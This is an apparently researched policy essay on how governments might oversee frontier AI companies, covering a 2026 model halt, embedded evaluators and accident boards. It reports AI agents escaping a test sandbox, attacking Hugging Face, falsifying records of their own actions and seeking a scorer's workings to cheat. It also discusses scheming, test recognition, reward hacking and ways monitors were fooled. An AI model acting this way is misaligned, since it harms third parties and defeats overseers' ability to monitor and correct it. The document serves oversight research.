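The government restored access in two steps. On 26 June it let a group of approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again. The letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), refers to the Commerce Department's evaluation of "diversion risks", the risk that the models would reach people who should not have them. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on the same ground. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, adds that Anthropic had agreed to look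 for security risks and address them proactively. Because the repair and the promises came at the same time, people outside the talks cannot tell how much each contributed to the decision.

If the official's account is right, CAISI and the NSA exercised independent technical judgment when they rejected the first repair, because they reviewed the company's evidence that the danger was gone and disagreed with it. The FAA did something similar in 2020 when it decided for itself whether Boeing's changes to the 737 MAX met FAA rules.

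### What governments can find out for themselves

CAISI tests models and advises, but it does not license them. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement laboratory. It relies on companies to give it access to models before release.

President Trump tried to make that access routine with an executive order on 2 June, ten days before the models went offline. He told federal agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers could share a model with the government up to 30 days before release and agree which "trusted partners" should get it first.

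The government and Anthropic disagree about whether the company followed the order. Administration officials complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" it, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government several times about the planned release and heard no objection.

After June the order looked less voluntary. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the order's process. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that on 26 June another developer announced that, at the government's request, it would release its new models first to a small group of partners. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was still on hold in early July while the company had daily technical talks with officials.

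Earlier access alone would not have prevented the June crisis, because the Commerce Department had tested Fable 5 before the launch. The UK AI Security Institute, a British government body that also tests models before release, got a different result. On launch day Xander Davies, who leads its red team (the group that attacks safeguards to find their weak points), announced "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. According to his account, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), the team found a technique within a few hours that got harmful answers to single questions. After two more days of testing, the technique also sometimes worked when the model carried out a series of actions with software tools.

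The British government's finding, which came from its own tests, was apparently more serious than Amazon's. Anthropic could still truthfully say that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. But its 12 June statement also described every potential jailbreak disclosed to it as harmless or minor, which is hard to reconcile with Davies's description. SiliconANGLE could not establish whether the British result had influenced the American order.

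The comparison doesn't prove that the American testers were less capable. They may have found the same weakness and decided it was not significant. The British team published an outline of its result, so others could compare it with Anthropic's claims. The public learned of the American view from unnamed people and from Anthropic.

The British institute has had much more money than its American counterpart. The UK government committed £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became the institute, while Congress provided up to $10 million for the American one in 2024. By 2025 the British institute had more than 100 technical staff. The gap between the two governments is smaller than the gap between their institutes, because the United States can also call on the NSA, whose specialists mostly work in secret.

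Neither body can force a company to hand over a model, and the British institute cannot stop a release. Britain also had no say in the American order. The British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies in the UK lost access overnight.

Anthropic has since promised the US government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside the testers, and a large share of computing power for government research. These offers are useful, but testers who rely on a company's computers can run only as many tests as the company's allocation allows. In Gujarat, auditors reported more truthfully under a system in which the plants they audited no longer paid them. A government that bought its own computing power would be protected in a similar way.

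Testing a model also can't show what users have already done with it. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and those records are the best place to look for real attacks that used Amazon's technique. Evidence of such an attack would have been far stronger grounds for a halt than a laboratory demonstration. Anthropic said nobody had shown it a jailbreak that led to a harmful result, but the government would need the records to check this claim.

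Officials also had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily others could find it

On Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first. The scale's criteria are sensible, but the companies writing it make models that a government might have to halt. A government could use the scale but have its own testers assign the scores. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends a permanent process in which the government collects reports of jailbreaks in one place, assesses their severity and responds accordingly (CNAS (2026)).

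### Fast action or unexplained action?

Supporters of the order can point to its speed. About a day passed between Jassy's warning and Lutnick's letter, and the models were offline within five hours of the letter. The NRC took about a week to close Peach Bottom after a tip, and the FAA took three days to ground the 737 MAX after the second crash. Unlike the NRC at Davis-Besse, the government acted while the danger was uncertain.

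Caution was also reasonable given what officials knew. Anthropic had said that its Mythos models were too dangerous for general release, so safety depended on the safeguards. The British team had just shown that a bypass could be extended within days from single answers to chains of actions. Officials could lift a mistaken halt, but they might not be able to undo the harm from a successful attack. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw Fable 5 and imposed the controls reluctantly after Amodei refused, according to Fortune (2026).

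Critics object that the government never stated its technical grounds. Before the NRC closed Peach Bottom, its inspectors had watched the control room, so it could say what they had seen. Lutnick's letter contained no comparable finding. Kessler confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the letter and said the law did not require them to.

Without an explanation, doubts about the administration's motive also grew. It had been fighting Anthropic for months over the military's use of the company's models. Senator Mark Warner asked whether national security was the real reason for the order, and Sacks denied that it was connected to the earlier dispute. A published technical finding would have given people outside the government a way to judge between Warner and Sacks.

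The legal basis was also unusual. Lutnick relied on a 2018 law on exports of emerging technology and on a rule meant to keep goods from foreign military intelligence services. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department had advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order stood on "very shaky legal ground".

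An export control is also poorly suited to this danger. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a British hospital's security team lost it. If weaker models could do everything Amazon had demonstrated, as Anthropic says, an attacker could have switched to one of them.

The government showed that it can act quickly, and its testers later showed that they can reject a company's evidence. But it has not shown that this kind of scrutiny informed the decision to take the models offline. It could clear up much of the doubt by publishing when the NSA or CAISI first ran Amazon's technique and how Fable 5 responded, without describing the technique.

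## Could inspectors be stationed inside AI companies?

A few outside evaluators already work inside AI companies, but only with the companies' consent. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, roughly the same access as its own risk staff. In November OpenAI signed narrower agreements with four organisations. These evaluators can find flaws that outsiders would miss, and they can publish at least some of what they learn. But they don't work for a regulator that could order a halt.

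### Bank supervisors as a model

Under Wills's proposal, the law would ban a company from, for example, training a model with more than a set amount of computing power unless it submitted to government supervision. Public servants would receive regular reports from the company, and could ask for more information, question its employees and observe internal meetings. They could respond to a problem with informal advice before using stronger powers, such as delaying a release. Wills takes this combination from banking and thinks it suits AI because officials can learn about the technology before they write detailed rules. The drawbacks include arbitrary decisions, uncertainty for companies about what they must do, and the risk that hackers will attack supervisors to obtain the companies' secrets.

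Large banks are probably a closer comparison for AI companies than nuclear plants, because a supervisor can read most of a bank's or an AI company's records from anywhere, while a nuclear inspector has to be at the plant to see whether a pump leaks. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned teams of 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest US banking groups. Some bank regulators station examiners in the banks' buildings, but British regulators mostly do not. The right to see any document and question anyone therefore matters more than being stationed in the building.

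Bank supervisors mainly check whether a bank manages its risks well, and they examine the underlying figures when something looks wrong. An AI supervisor could work the same way, starting with the company's safety procedures and repeating a test if the result seemed surprising. Continuous supervision is expensive, but only a handful of American companies train the most capable models.

Security is still one clear advantage of physical presence. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a GovAI paper by Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), points out that remote testing can expose the credentials for a powerful model to theft. An attacker who stole them might be able to copy the model or remove its safeguards. An evaluator on site can use the company's own computers, which makes it safer for the company to show more. The paper calls this arrangement an embedded assessment, in which independent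 evaluators get access to internal systems, staff and documents comparable to that of employees who do similar work.

### What a test of the finished model can miss

Most outside evaluators have tested models shortly before release by sending them requests and studying the answers. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues that outsiders should also review how a company trained the model. Apollo is mainly concerned about scheming, in which a model appears to follow instructions while covertly pursuing another goal.

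According to Charnock and colleagues' summary of Apollo's argument, scheming can become more common during training and then become hidden. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators can read it. During training, a model may stop writing down the incriminating part or learn to phrase it innocently. Tests of the final version would then miss scheming that tests of versions saved halfway through training would have found.

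During one stage of training, the share of cases in which OpenAI's o3 model wrote that it might be in a test rose from 2% to more than 20%. An evaluator with only the final model could measure the second figure but could not see when the change began or which training tasks came before it.

Ordinary testing is less reliable when a model can recognise tests. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that leading models can already distinguish tests from real use very reliably. Apollo Research (2026) warns that such a model, if it can also deceive, could behave well for evaluators and differently afterwards. It concludes that outside evaluators need deeper access, including to the model's internal workings.

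Companies also use new models internally to write code, run experiments and help train other models. A model that a company never plans to release may never go through a pre-release test, even if it can change the company's most sensitive systems.

Apollo accepts that developers understand their own training runs better than outsiders can. But it argues that detecting scheming takes different skills, which one evaluator could develop and use at several companies. An outsider could also examine secret material and publish only the conclusion. Apollo carries out such assessments, so it has a stake in this argument, but the technical point about training would hold no matter who did them.

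### What an AI inspector would look at

Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to begin with three things: how a company monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what it allows them to do, and how it trains its models. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself using software tools. Companies use other AI systems, called monitors, to read records of what agents do and flag suspicious behaviour for review. The whole arrangement works only if every step does:

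chance of stopping a harmful action = chance a monitor covers it × chance the monitor flags it × chance someone reviews the flag in time

Suppose, hypothetically, that a company's monitors see 95% of harmful actions and flag 80% of those, and that its reviewers reach half of the flags in time to stop the action. The company would then stop only 38% of harmful actions, although it could truthfully report that its monitors catch 80% of those they see. An inspector who could test the monitors but not check how reviewers handle the flags would not discover this.

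Monitoring can also miss dangerous activity even when it covers nearly all traffic. OpenAI reported that its monitors covered more than 99.9% of internal traffic. But in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from cybersecurity tests. The monitors that read agents' reasoning did not run on those tests. An inspector therefore needs to know which activities are unmonitored, as well as how many.

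A trial at Anthropic in March 2026 is good evidence that someone inside can find such gaps. One METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of the company's monitoring system. The researcher found that changing one setting could make an agent's traffic look as if it came from a different program, which let the agent avoid monitoring. The system also missed work that agents passed to other agents, and simple tricks fooled the monitors even when they had been warned about the attack. METR thought the first flaw would have been very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure. A simplified copy of the system, given to a remote tester, might not have contained that flaw.

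An inspector could test the limits on agents by telling a capable model to try to escape from its sandbox, a sealed-off part of a computer system. The inspector could also look for agents that hold passwords or can obtain computing power they don't need. These checks would show what an agent could do if the monitors failed.

During training, an inspector would test saved versions of a model and check a random sample of its training tasks for any that reward cheating. Companies do not catch all training problems in time. Anthropic has reported that a technical error made rewards depend partly on a model's private reasoning in 8% of training episodes. A model trained this way could learn to write reasoning that pleases its trainers and hides what it is doing.

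### Judging a finding without agreed limits

A nuclear plant's licence limits how long the reactor may run with a broken safety pump, and engineers have an accepted way to estimate how much a fault raises the chance of damage to the reactor core. AI researchers have no agreed way to make such an estimate. The METR researcher could show that Anthropic's monitors were easy to fool, but no rule specified how unreliable they could become before Anthropic had to stop using its agents.

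Disputes about AI safety are therefore often about whether the evidence is good enough. In May 2026, METR published a review of the section on automated AI research in one of Anthropic's risk reports and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its models were used. METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its sample size and how it framed its questions, among other problems. Anthropic's conclusion could still have been right. When Japan Atomic Power failed to prove its case at Tsuruga, the regulator refused to let the reactor restart, but METR's finding had no such legal effect.

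The tests can also fail. Anthropic's model Hacker-Opus was strongly inclined to seek rewards, and one version of it showed a strong tendency to take part in a simulated Hugging Face attack. Yet Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated evaluations did not detect severe misalignment. An inspector who relied on those evaluations would have been misled.

This uncertainty supports Wills's case for giving supervisors discretion, because officials can't yet write a rule that covers every danger. It also makes that discretion harder to check. Without an agreed limit, neither the company nor a court can easily tell whether a supervisor's order to halt was reasonable.

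### GovAI's seven design questions

Charnock and colleagues' paper, published on 21 September 2026, sets out seven questions that a company and its evaluators need to settle.

| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Monitoring of agents, limits on agents, model training and behaviour | All of these at first, and other areas later |
| How do they gather evidence? | Testing systems, questioning staff, reading records | All of these, with the same access as comparable employees |
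| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, until the work is done, continuously | Continuously |
| When do they assess? | When the company chooses, on a schedule, after certain events, unannounced | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree them in advance, and make the company explain any refusal of access |
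| What do they publish? | Nothing, a notice that the review took place, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
| Who hears about serious concerns? | No set person, a senior employee, the board, a government body | A senior employee, then the board, and eventually government |

The paper favours continuous access because AI companies change their systems so often that a periodic review soon goes out of date. A company that chooses when to invite evaluators may pick a time when it expects a good result. But evaluators who stay a long time may become too close to the company, so the paper suggests that colleagues based elsewhere periodically check their findings. Those checks are worth having from the start, since one New York Fed supervisor told Beim that capture set in within three weeks.

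Before publication, the company could correct factual errors and remove narrow categories of sensitive information, but it could not remove a finding just for being embarrassing. Charnock and colleagues also consider an exit clause that would let a company withdraw before its evaluators publish. This might persuade more companies to take part, but they could use it to suppress the worst findings. Their final recommendation is that companies should not be able to block publication.

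Companies have reasons to hesitate before admitting evaluators. An evaluator might later take a job with a competitor, so the paper suggests a waiting period like the year that some senior US bank examiners must wait before working for a bank they supervised. A court might also demand the evaluators' records, as one court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. As long as the system is voluntary, a company that admits evaluators accepts risks that a more secretive competitor avoids. A law requiring all companies to admit them would remove that disadvantage.

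### Anthropic's programme

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to hosting an outside review team with ongoing access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on 12 September by promising independent evaluators "employee-like access."

The negotiations that followed were difficult. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. On 14 October METR proposed its own conditions, including private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms the next day.

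Six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues. METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto these, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories it defined beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, but can't reveal what Anthropic removed. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks.

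METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. The last exclusion could matter for safety because a new architecture might give a model more control over its written reasoning, making it harder to monitor. Charnock and colleagues list this among the things evaluators could measure. METR could still test the effect on a finished model, but it would find it harder to predict the problem from the design.

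METR is the only organisation with this level of access. Anthropic's middle tier gives evaluators less information but similar freedom to publish. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons on those terms.

On 20 October and 5 November, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. METR had reviewed such reports before it received the new access, so a better test of the programme will be what METR's staff find that Anthropic has not written down.

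### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November

OpenAI had tried a more restricted arrangement that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring system. The researchers were accompanied on site and worked on OpenAI devices that stayed there. OpenAI received a 61-page report and could redact the broad summary released to the public. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers were not free to disclose the redactions.

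On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors for the first phase of a larger programme. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said the agreements also supported its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between the government and leading AI companies. The table draws mainly on the newsletter thezvi.

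| Assessor | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by reward | METR sets priorities within that run; a broader check of the monitors awaits agreement |
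| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

Apollo's task is the most clearly defined. It will check four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but it may not ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

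The rules on talking to employees are much tighter. OpenAI approves in advance whom Apollo may speak to. If anyone else at the company approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns only from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it, although it may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm it. This protects OpenAI against rumours but makes it hard for an employee to report a manager in confidence. Regulators sometimes rely on tips, as when the NRC learned from one that operators were asleep at Peach Bottom.

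Critics said the agreements fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI often approves each member of an assessor's team. A post on thezvi welcomed the choice of partners but objected that none of them would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

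Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also accused it of retreating from the promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. They may have a grievance, but the terms support their accusation. Someone who needs permission to talk to colleagues and cannot read their messages doesn't have an employee's access.

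OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and have a process for getting statements about things they learn informally. It also acknowledged that METR's task was narrower than METR had proposed. Standards are indeed lacking, but that cannot explain why OpenAI offered METR so much less than Anthropic had a month earlier.

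### How the terms compare with the NRC's

| | NRC resident inspector | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right of entry | Federal rules | Anthropic's consent | OpenAI's consent |
| Employer | The government | A non-profit | Four private organisations |
| Pay | A government salary | METR takes no payment from the company | METR takes no payment from the company |
| Choice of what to inspect | Anything in the plant that bears on safety | Risks, incidents and practices, with three kinds of information excluded | A scope agreed with OpenAI |
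| Length of stay | Up to seven years | Ongoing | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| What follows a finding | Senior officials can order a shutdown | METR can publish it | OpenAI receives it, and the assessor can publish some of it |

A legal right of entry matters most when a company no longer wants inspectors on site. After an embarrassing report, an AI company could let its agreement with outside evaluators expire or offer a narrower one, whereas a nuclear operator has to keep admitting its inspectors. The possibility of losing access could make evaluators more cautious even if no company ever threatened to withdraw it.

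METR says it takes no payment for its evaluations, although companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have given it free access to models. Refusing payment avoids part of the problem in Gujarat, where polluting plants chose and paid their auditors. But Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their evaluators, which would give an evaluator a reason to please the company even without payment.

Apollo's four months and Transluce's six weeks are much shorter than the one to two years that resident inspectors said they needed to get to know a plant. Long experience may be less useful at an AI company, where the systems an inspector has learned can change within months. But evaluators who leave can't follow those changes or check that the company has fixed the problems they found. METR and Redwood had not verified OpenAI's repairs when they published their summary in October, whereas an NRC resident could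 check a plant's repairs in person.

The widest gap is in the last row, because the NRC can order a shutdown and the evaluators' organisations cannot. Charnock and colleagues found no formal procedure for escalating a concern in METR's March trial, although Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious findings. Under their proposal, a concern would go to the company's managers and board before it reached the government. That order makes sense when the concern is a weak monitoring system, but it would be too slow if agents were already attacking someone.

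### Private evaluators or public inspectors?

Leicht, who writes about AI policy, wants the US government to rely on private evaluators. The evaluators would investigate incidents, keep a permanent presence at AI companies, and communicate directly with officials. One reason is that the government has too few people with the right skills. Another is that several departments are competing to control AI policy, so expertise built up in one could go to waste if another won. Private evaluators could work for whichever department won.

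Leicht also expects employees to talk more freely to people they already know. If National Security Agency officials joined an internal discussion, for example, employees might stop talking. Leicht considers placing government officials inside private companies too intrusive, and compares it to the Chinese Communist Party's presence in Chinese firms.

The first of these arguments is the hardest to answer in the short term, because the NRC took years to recruit and train its resident inspectors. The objection about intrusion is weaker, because government inspectors already work inside nuclear plants, slaughterhouses and the largest banks, and the law limits what they may do there.

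Familiarity with evaluators can get employees to talk, but it can also make the evaluators lenient. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluators are too close to the leading companies. An Anthropic employee had recently moved to METR, and a lead investigator of the Hugging Face attack is married to a researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR said that the researcher joined the board after the investigation ended and that METR takes no funding from leading AI companies. Public inspectors would come from the same small field, but the law could require them to disclose such ties and wait before taking a job with a company they had inspected.

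Leicht thinks evaluators would become tougher once the government required companies to admit them. That is plausible, because companies could no longer punish a critical evaluator by withdrawing the invitation. But Leicht would begin with informal pressure, with a White House official phoning a company to ask it to let evaluators in. Companies would probably agree because they want to stay on good terms with the administration. Evaluators admitted this way would depend less on the company and more on the White House. Since the Supreme Court's ruling in June, the heads of a new public inspectorate might have little more protection from the President than these evaluators would, but a law could at least give their inspectors a right to enter without a White House request.

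Public and private inspectors could also work together. State and federal bank examiners once did, and their results were stricter than after they began taking turns. Private evaluators could supply skills that the government lacks, while public inspectors could supply the right to enter and a way to get an order issued. The government would still need enough experts to know when an evaluator was wrong. Leicht accepts that it will need some capacity of its own to oversee the evaluators, and calls this an open problem.

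## Would an accident board or licensed auditors work for AI?

An accident board could work for AI if it had a legal right to companies' records. In August 2026 three outside researchers reported that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, far more than people had assumed. But OpenAI had invited the researchers, limited their questions and could redact their report. Two bills in Congress would create permanent boards, though only one is known to include the power to demand evidence. Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would make the largest AI developers hire licensed private auditors. These auditors would have wide access but would probably depend on the companies they audit for income, as Gujarat's pollution auditors did.

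### METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an AI agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness. Agents got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, mostly between 11 and 13 July, without OpenAI noticing. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data were affected. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible.

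On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an outside inquiry by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms. The researchers were to spend two days at OpenAI but ended up spending six, over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, such as what the agents did, why they did it and whether they hid it. The researchers could not investigate how the behaviour had developed in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned repairs were adequate. They also had to leave out the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July.

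They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. People had assumed that one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

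The inquiry also changed the explanation of the attack, which press reports had described as an attempt to steal the test's answers. The agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of setting up the board. They believed an automated scorer would reject an answer obtained by the wrong method, and they hoped to find out at Hugging Face how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check. Some exercises were impossible to solve as intended, which encouraged agents to look for ways to cheat. Removing those exercises might therefore have done a lot to prevent the attack, while hiding the answers better would have done little.

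### How the evidence grew

On the first visit, OpenAI gave the researchers about 80 agent transcripts and then about 200 more. The transcripts record an agent's actions and written reasoning, and OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test whether the transcripts were complete, METR took 15 messages about the attack from the board, looked in them for the agents that had written the messages, and found only three. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the activity.

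OpenAI then supplied a much larger set, chosen by a simple search that the researchers could check. They now had about 1,300 transcripts and could match 99 of 100 sampled messages to an agent, though some of the matches were only likely. With a sample that small, agents missing from the set could still have written nearly 5% of the messages, but the coverage was far better than before.

The researchers learned only on this third visit that agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions. They found this in about 7% of the transcripts, always as small experiments. If the inquiry had ended after two days as planned, it would have missed this and relied on a minority of the evidence, selected by the company under investigation. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the researchers back, but it could have refused.

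Anthropic's experience also shows why outsiders should be able to run the search themselves. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its test sessions and found that its models had broken into three companies. In September it disclosed a fourth incident, in sessions that the first review had missed. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* reports that Anthropic engaged METR for eight weeks, gave it transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allowed employees to share confidential information with it. These terms are much better than OpenAI's, but they still depend on a contract with Anthropic.

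### Who controlled the report

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except a general description of the terms. It also limited METR to 30 word-for-word extracts from the agents' reasoning. METR could state whether the redactions mattered, and wrote that, apart from the redactions marked in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

METR also admits that it worried about discouraging AI companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some drafting and editing decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. The NTSB does not face this problem because it does not need a company's invitation to investigate a crash.

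On the same day, OpenAI published its own 37-page account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. It covers the months before the attack and the response afterwards, neither of which METR could examine. The report says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate its main findings. Forlini points out that it omits the instructions OpenAI gave the agents. METR had no chance to check the report before publication, so the public must rely on OpenAI and advisers it engaged to judge whether the safeguards were adequate.

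The inquiry took four weeks from the agreement to the report, much less time than a typical NTSB investigation takes. But Hugging Face had shut the agents out more than six weeks before the report appeared, so the full findings, like those of the accident boards, came too late to stop the activity.

### What would replace wreckage and flight recorders?

An AI investigator needs logs of what the system did, a saved copy of the model and a way to replay the events. Public reports of AI incidents usually contain none of these. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that existing reporting relies largely on public data, which leave out sensitive evidence such as an agent's written reasoning or browsing history.

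The records that METR received were extensive but had gaps. The transcripts did not show when each action happened, and OpenAI said it did not have enough time or computing power to reconstruct all the times. METR therefore estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. OpenAI retrieved exact times for 20 actions so that METR could check its method. In a larger test, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was off by nine hours. Some of the record also disappeared when OpenAI's systems restarted an agent's working environment.

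The agents also had access to some of the evidence. By 19 July they had administrator access to the system that held the message board, and OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents changed or deleted messages, but cannot rule it out. An airliner's recorder survives because engineers built it to withstand a crash. The equivalent for AI would be a log that the agents can add to but not alter, stored where they have no access.

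Investigators can rerun a test with a saved model, which they can't do with a wrecked aircraft. In a hypothetical case, they run the test 100 times with an impossible task and 100 times with a solvable one, in a sealed copy of the original environment. If agents try to break out 12 times in the first set and twice in the second, the impossible task is a likely cause, because a difference that large would rarely arise by chance. Investigators could also test versions saved earlier in training to see when the behaviour began. Reruns have limits, because a model may recognise the test and outside websites will have changed.

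METR could not do this because about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an experimental model that OpenAI had since deactivated and encrypted. OpenAI's own researchers could not use it either. Those are reasonable precautions when a model has just attacked another company, but an accident board would need the power to stop the developer from deleting the model and to have it run under supervision.

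A board would also need its own computing power and analysts. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so METR had AI agents read them, using about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. These readers ran mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attackers. The readers made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. METR found no sign that the readers lied, but doubts it would have noticed if they had. An AI board could at least check each result with models from more than one developer.

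### Two proposed accident boards

Senator Edward Markey's Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act would create an independent federal board. The House bill, the ROOT CAUSE Act, would put a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps protect government networks and critical infrastructure. The table draws on ExecutiveGov and SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* for Markey's bill, and on Infosecurity Magazine and ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* for the ROOT CAUSE Act.

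| | Markey's bill | ROOT CAUSE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Independent | Inside CISA |
| Members | Five, named by the President and confirmed by the Senate | Chosen under membership and conflict-of-interest rules |
| Evidence | Subpoenas | Rules on access to information |
| What it can investigate | Major cyber incidents in federal civilian systems and others, especially critical infrastructure; near misses; failures of oversight | Major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI |
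| How an inquiry starts | For major incidents and the other subjects above | By majority vote, under published criteria |
| What it publishes | Findings and recommendations | Criteria for choosing incidents |
| Power to order changes | None | None |

Markey's board is much closer to the NTSB, which Congress separated from the regulators it might have to criticise. The staff of a board inside CISA would depend on the agency, yet might have to report that it had ignored a warning. Markey's bill expressly lets the board examine breakdowns in regulatory oversight.

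The government has already tried a board, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which it set up inside the Department of Homeland Security in 2022. The board had no subpoena power, but in 2024 it strongly criticised Microsoft's security after a Chinese intrusion into the company's email service. In January 2025 the department dismissed the board's members while they were investigating Chinese break-ins at American telephone companies. Such a board can reach tough conclusions when companies cooperate, but it may not last long enough to finish an investigation. Although a law would make a new board harder to abolish, its members, like those of Markey's board, might have little protection from dismissal under the Supreme Court's June ruling.

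The other large difference is the power to obtain evidence. Infosecurity Magazine describes rules on access to information in the ROOT CAUSE Act but reports no subpoena power. Without that power, the board would have to negotiate for transcripts, as METR did. Even a subpoena can't recover what a company has deleted or never recorded, as the NTSB found with Boeing's door plug. An AI board would therefore need rules in force before an incident, such as requiring companies to keep agents' logs for a fixed period and to preserve everything relevant once something goes wrong.

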